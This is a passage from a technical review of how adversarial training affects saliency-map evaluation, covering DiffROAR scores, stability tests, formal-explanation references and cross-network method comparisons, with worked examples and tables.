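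A robust alternative shrinks each of the five features towards zero by 0.35, sets any feature within 0.35 of zero to zero, and then adds the results. An attack can then no longer use the empty features, and the signal feature still contributes at least 0.3 in the right direction. Because this function is flat near zero, its gradient is zero at the four empty positions and non-zero only at the signal. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained on this data with a budget of 0.35. They also proved that, for very wide ordinary networks with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at every position that could hold the signal. They left to future work a general explanation of how adversarial training reduces leakage.

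BlockMNIST is the best evidence that a higher score can reflect a real improvement. The gradient correctly measures how each network would respond to a small change in its input, but people usually read a saliency map as showing which pixels produced the prediction. That reading is wrong for the ordinary network and approximately right for the adversarially trained one, so the gradient became more reliable only for explaining the adversarially trained network.

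### Where the benefit is small or missing

More adversarial training doesn't always give a higher DiffROAR score. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, measured the score on ImageNette, averaging over nine fractions of pixels and three training runs. In the table, group training limits how much each patch of pixels can change.

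| Training and budget | DiffROAR | Gini index (sparsity) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81 | 0.47 | 89.04% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.01 | 2.95 | 0.57 | 90.46% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.62 | 84.13% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.10 | 1.97 | 0.66 | 78.85% |
| Group, 0.10 | 2.57 | 0.50 | 86.83% |
| Group, 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.49 | 87.57% |
| Group, 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 83.80% |

The smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget gave the best DiffROAR score among the $\ell_\infty$ runs and the highest accuracy in the table. At a budget of 0.10, the maps were much sparser, but the score was almost back to its value after ordinary training. Group training at the two larger budgets gave lower scores than ordinary training. Every score is within 1.5 percentage points of the score after ordinary training, and the results have no error margins, so the order of the rows is uncertain. Still, the results show that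 sparser maps don't necessarily score better on usefulness.

Gong and colleagues also used artificial images with known answers. Each has a background, a region that shows where the object is, and features that determine its class. They scored the same explanation maps in two ways. When they treated the three parts as different levels of importance, $\ell_\infty$ training lowered recall from 9.9% to 6.4% and precision from 32.6% to 29.2%. When they counted the location region as background, it raised recall from 44.5% to 65.1% and precision from 16.2% to 30.8%. Adversarial training had weakened the maps' response to the location region, which is an improvement only if the location should not matter.

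Most of this evidence comes from images. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) argues that the benefit may not extend to other data, because robust features there match human-recognisable patterns less closely, and that adversarial training can then reduce the fidelity of explanations. This is a position paper that deliberately collects negative interactions and has no experiments of its own, so it gives a reason for caution but doesn't measure the effect. In the housing experiment described earlier, which used tabular data, adversarial training made counterfactuals more plausible at the decision boundary but less plausible further in.

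Deletion tests are also harder to interpret for tabular data. Replacing an applicant's income with the average while leaving the job and the loan unchanged may produce an applicant who couldn't exist. Sarpong and Commey point out that replacing a feature independently of the others is guaranteed to give the same result as averaging over its realistic values given the others only if the features are independent. A change in the score after adversarial training could therefore reflect how the network treats impossible applicants.

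### Stability tests

A stability test checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

1. Compute the saliency map of the original input.
2. Choose nearby inputs with the same predicted class, by adding random noise, taking similar training examples or running an attack that tries to change the map.
3. Compute the map of each nearby input.
4. Compare it with the original map, for example by its distance or by the share of top-ranked pixels that the two have in common.
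5. Report the average difference or the largest one.

The network also affects this kind of test, as the two linear models show. If the method multiplies the gradient by the input, raising every feature by 0.1 changes the map by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.37 for model A and 0.23 for model B. Relative to the map's length, the change is 10% for both, so the method looks more stable on B only because B's weights are smaller.

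Another test measures the smallest change to a method's top-ranked features that alters the prediction. A smaller change counts as better, because it suggests that the method has identified the features that matter. With the earlier margins of 0.45 for A and 0.4 for B, altering the prediction through feature 1 alone takes a change of 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B. The exact gradient therefore scores worse on B, the more robust model. Because this test measures a critical ε for a subset of the features, adversarial training will tend to worsen the score even if the explanations are just as good.

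Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that such tests expose weaknesses in the network, not in the explanation method. They compared well-trained networks with versions trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR10, the well-trained network had an accuracy of 83.9% and the other 56.9%. Integrated Gradients ranked last on a standard stability measure for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last. A user who chose a method by this test would choose differently depending on how long the network had trained.

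They instead compare only inputs for which the network gives similar outputs. For each image, they train a generative model to produce images that look like it, get the same class and have a logit for that class within a chosen distance δ of the original's. The score is the average distance between the maps. With this measure, the methods ranked in the same order on the well-trained and the poorly trained networks.

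This is a reasonable way to reduce the network's influence, but a constant ranking can still be wrong. A method could really be more stable on one network than on another, and a good test should detect that difference. The limit δ also depends on the scale of the logits. A difference of 5 is large for a network whose logits run from −3 to 3 and small for one whose logits run into the hundreds. Kiourti and colleagues also compared good training with poor training, not ordinary training with adversarial training, so their results show that rankings can change with the network, but not how adversarial training affects them.

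The choice of nearby inputs can create another bias. Kiourti and colleagues found that random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused misclassification in about half of the noisy images they generated, and noise of up to 0.06 did so in 85%. A test that keeps only inputs with an unchanged prediction would discard these misclassified images. An adversarially trained network would probably keep its prediction on more of the noisy images, so the test would cover a different set of inputs.

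When a test uses an attack to measure stability, a map can look stable only because the attack failed. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a logit stays constant until a unit switches on or off, so an attack on the map often has no slope to follow. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that earlier studies got around this by changing the activations for the evaluation. This gives the attack a usable slope, but the tested network is no longer exactly the original. The same paper warns that a network may reach its greatest attribution stability only after its accuracy has fallen to chance. A network that ignores its input has the same map everywhere, so it passes any stability test. For this reason, the paper reports accuracy alongside stability and measures changes in a map's direction rather than its size.

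Stability is also a poor indicator of faithfulness. In Kiourti and colleagues' results, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, measured by whether the attributions of groups of pixels matched the change in output when those pixels were removed. Integrated Gradients was less stable but had higher fidelity. Similarity scores between maps can also be misleading. Gong and colleagues compared maps from separately trained networks and found that a sparsified version of SmoothGrad scored well on structural similarity because its maps were nearly empty, even though the pixels it highlighted differed between networks.

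### Formal explanations as a reference

Researchers can use formal explanations to score saliency maps without blanking pixels or training a new network. They hold the k top-ranked pixels fixed, let the others vary within the budget ε, and use a verifier to check whether an adversarial example exists. The score is the smallest k for which none exists. Every input the verifier considers is within ε of the original, so it stays close to a real image when ε is small. But the test then covers only small changes, and it can't give an exact score when the verifier runs out of time.

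For model A, with a margin of 0.45 and a budget of 0.1, the gradient's top-ranked feature is sufficient on its own, so the gradient scores 1, the best possible result on this model. Model B is ε-robust at the same budget, so every method scores 0, including a random ranking. The gradient's better score on B therefore gives no information about the method.

A simpler approach is to compute one formal explanation and check how much it overlaps with the map's top-ranked features. This can penalise a correct map. Model A has two formal explanations, {1} and {2}, and the algorithm may return either. If it returns {2}, the gradient's top feature doesn't match, even though the gradient is exact. A fairer reference would include every feature that belongs to at least one formal explanation, but listing all the explanations is often infeasible for images.

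Adversarial training leaves fewer images on which this kind of test can distinguish between methods. In Wu and colleagues' MNIST experiment, about 288 of 300 correctly classified images had non-empty explanations, and so were usable, after ordinary training, compared with 143 after adversarial training. If a method passes the test on half of the usable images, this drop widens the 95% interval for its pass rate from about ±6 percentage points to ±8. Getting 288 usable images after adversarial training would take a sample of about 604. In Li's earlier run, only 16 of 100 images were usable, so the interval would be ±25 points.

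Keeping the ε-robust images in the sample causes a worse problem. Suppose a map passes if its top 50 pixels are sufficient. Every map then passes on an ε-robust image. On the other images, suppose a saliency method passes 40% of the time and a random ranking passes 10% of the time, both before and after training.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust images | 4% | 52.3% |
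| Saliency method passes | 42% | 71% |
| Random ranking passes | 14% | 57% |
| Difference | 29 points | 14 points |

The saliency method's score rises by 29 points although it does no better on any image where it could have failed. Its advantage over a random ranking falls by half. Excluding the ε-robust images removes this effect but leaves only images on which the network is still fragile, and a method may do better or worse on those than on typical images. The relative budgets suggested earlier, which set ε to a multiple of each image's critical ε, would keep every image in the sample.

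### Comparing methods across networks

To separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the network, a study needs to run several methods on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. Suppose a test on which a random ranking scores zero gives these invented scores.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20 | 45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 30 | 50 |

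Integrated Gradients scores higher than the gradient on both networks. Comparing the gradient on the adversarially trained network (45) with Integrated Gradients on the ordinary one (30) makes the gradient look better, but its gain of 25 points came from changing the network. If Integrated Gradients had scored only 40 after adversarial training, the gradient would have been better on that network, and the choice of method would depend on which network someone wanted to explain.

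No published study seems to have run a broad set of methods through this comparison to see whether adversarial training changes their ranking. The existing evidence is partial and mixed. On all three datasets in Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order on relative output stability after ordinary and adversarial training. In Margeloiu and colleagues' study of skin lesions, different saliency methods looked best at different training budgets.

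Adversarial training may also make explanation methods harder to tell apart. For a linear model with a reference input of zero, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input give identical maps. If adversarial training makes a network closer to linear around its inputs, these two methods should agree more often, and their scores should move closer together. In ordinary use, agreement between methods has plenty of room to increase. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.
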